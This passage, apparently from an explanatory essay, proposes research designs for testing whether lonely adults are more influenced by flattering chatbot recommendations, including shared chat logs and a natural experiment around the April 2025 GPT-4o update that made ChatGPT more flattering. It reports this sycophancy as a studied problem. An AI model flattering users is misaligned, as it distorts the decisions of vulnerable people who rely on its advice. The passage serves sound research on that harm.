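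Low-stakes tasks, like the choice between puzzles suggested earlier for children, can fill some of these gaps. Lonely adults and other adults could choose between two free short films after an honest or a flattering recommendation. The main doubt is whether a vulnerability works the same way when more is at stake, because someone who lets a chatbot choose her film may be far more careful with her savings. Researchers could safely test a small increase in stakes by offering some participants a few dollars for a good choice and checking whether the difference between lonely and other adults changes.

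Chat logs that volunteers share along with questionnaires about loneliness or sleep can cover real problems and months of use. But the chatbot's replies in these logs are not randomly assigned. Lonely people may ask more personal questions and receive warmer answers, so a stronger reaction among them could come from the answers rather than the loneliness. People who are ashamed of their conversations are also unlikely to share them.

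A natural experiment can reduce the first of these problems. It uses a change that happens for reasons unrelated to any user's state of mind, such as a chatbot update. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 made ChatGPT more flattering without any researcher exposing people to flattery. If a group of consenting users had already answered a loneliness questionnaire, researchers could have compared the change in lonely users' ratings and time spent on ChatGPT with the change in everyone else's. The comparison would cancel out anything that affected both groups equally that week.

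The effect of a public holiday would not cancel out if it changed lonely people's habits more than other people's. Releasing an update to randomly chosen users first would solve this, because researchers could compare lonely users who had the new version with lonely users still waiting for it, and do the same for everyone else. Companies already release updates in stages, but they would have to give researchers access to the data. The volunteers would also have to fill in the questionnaire before the update arrived.
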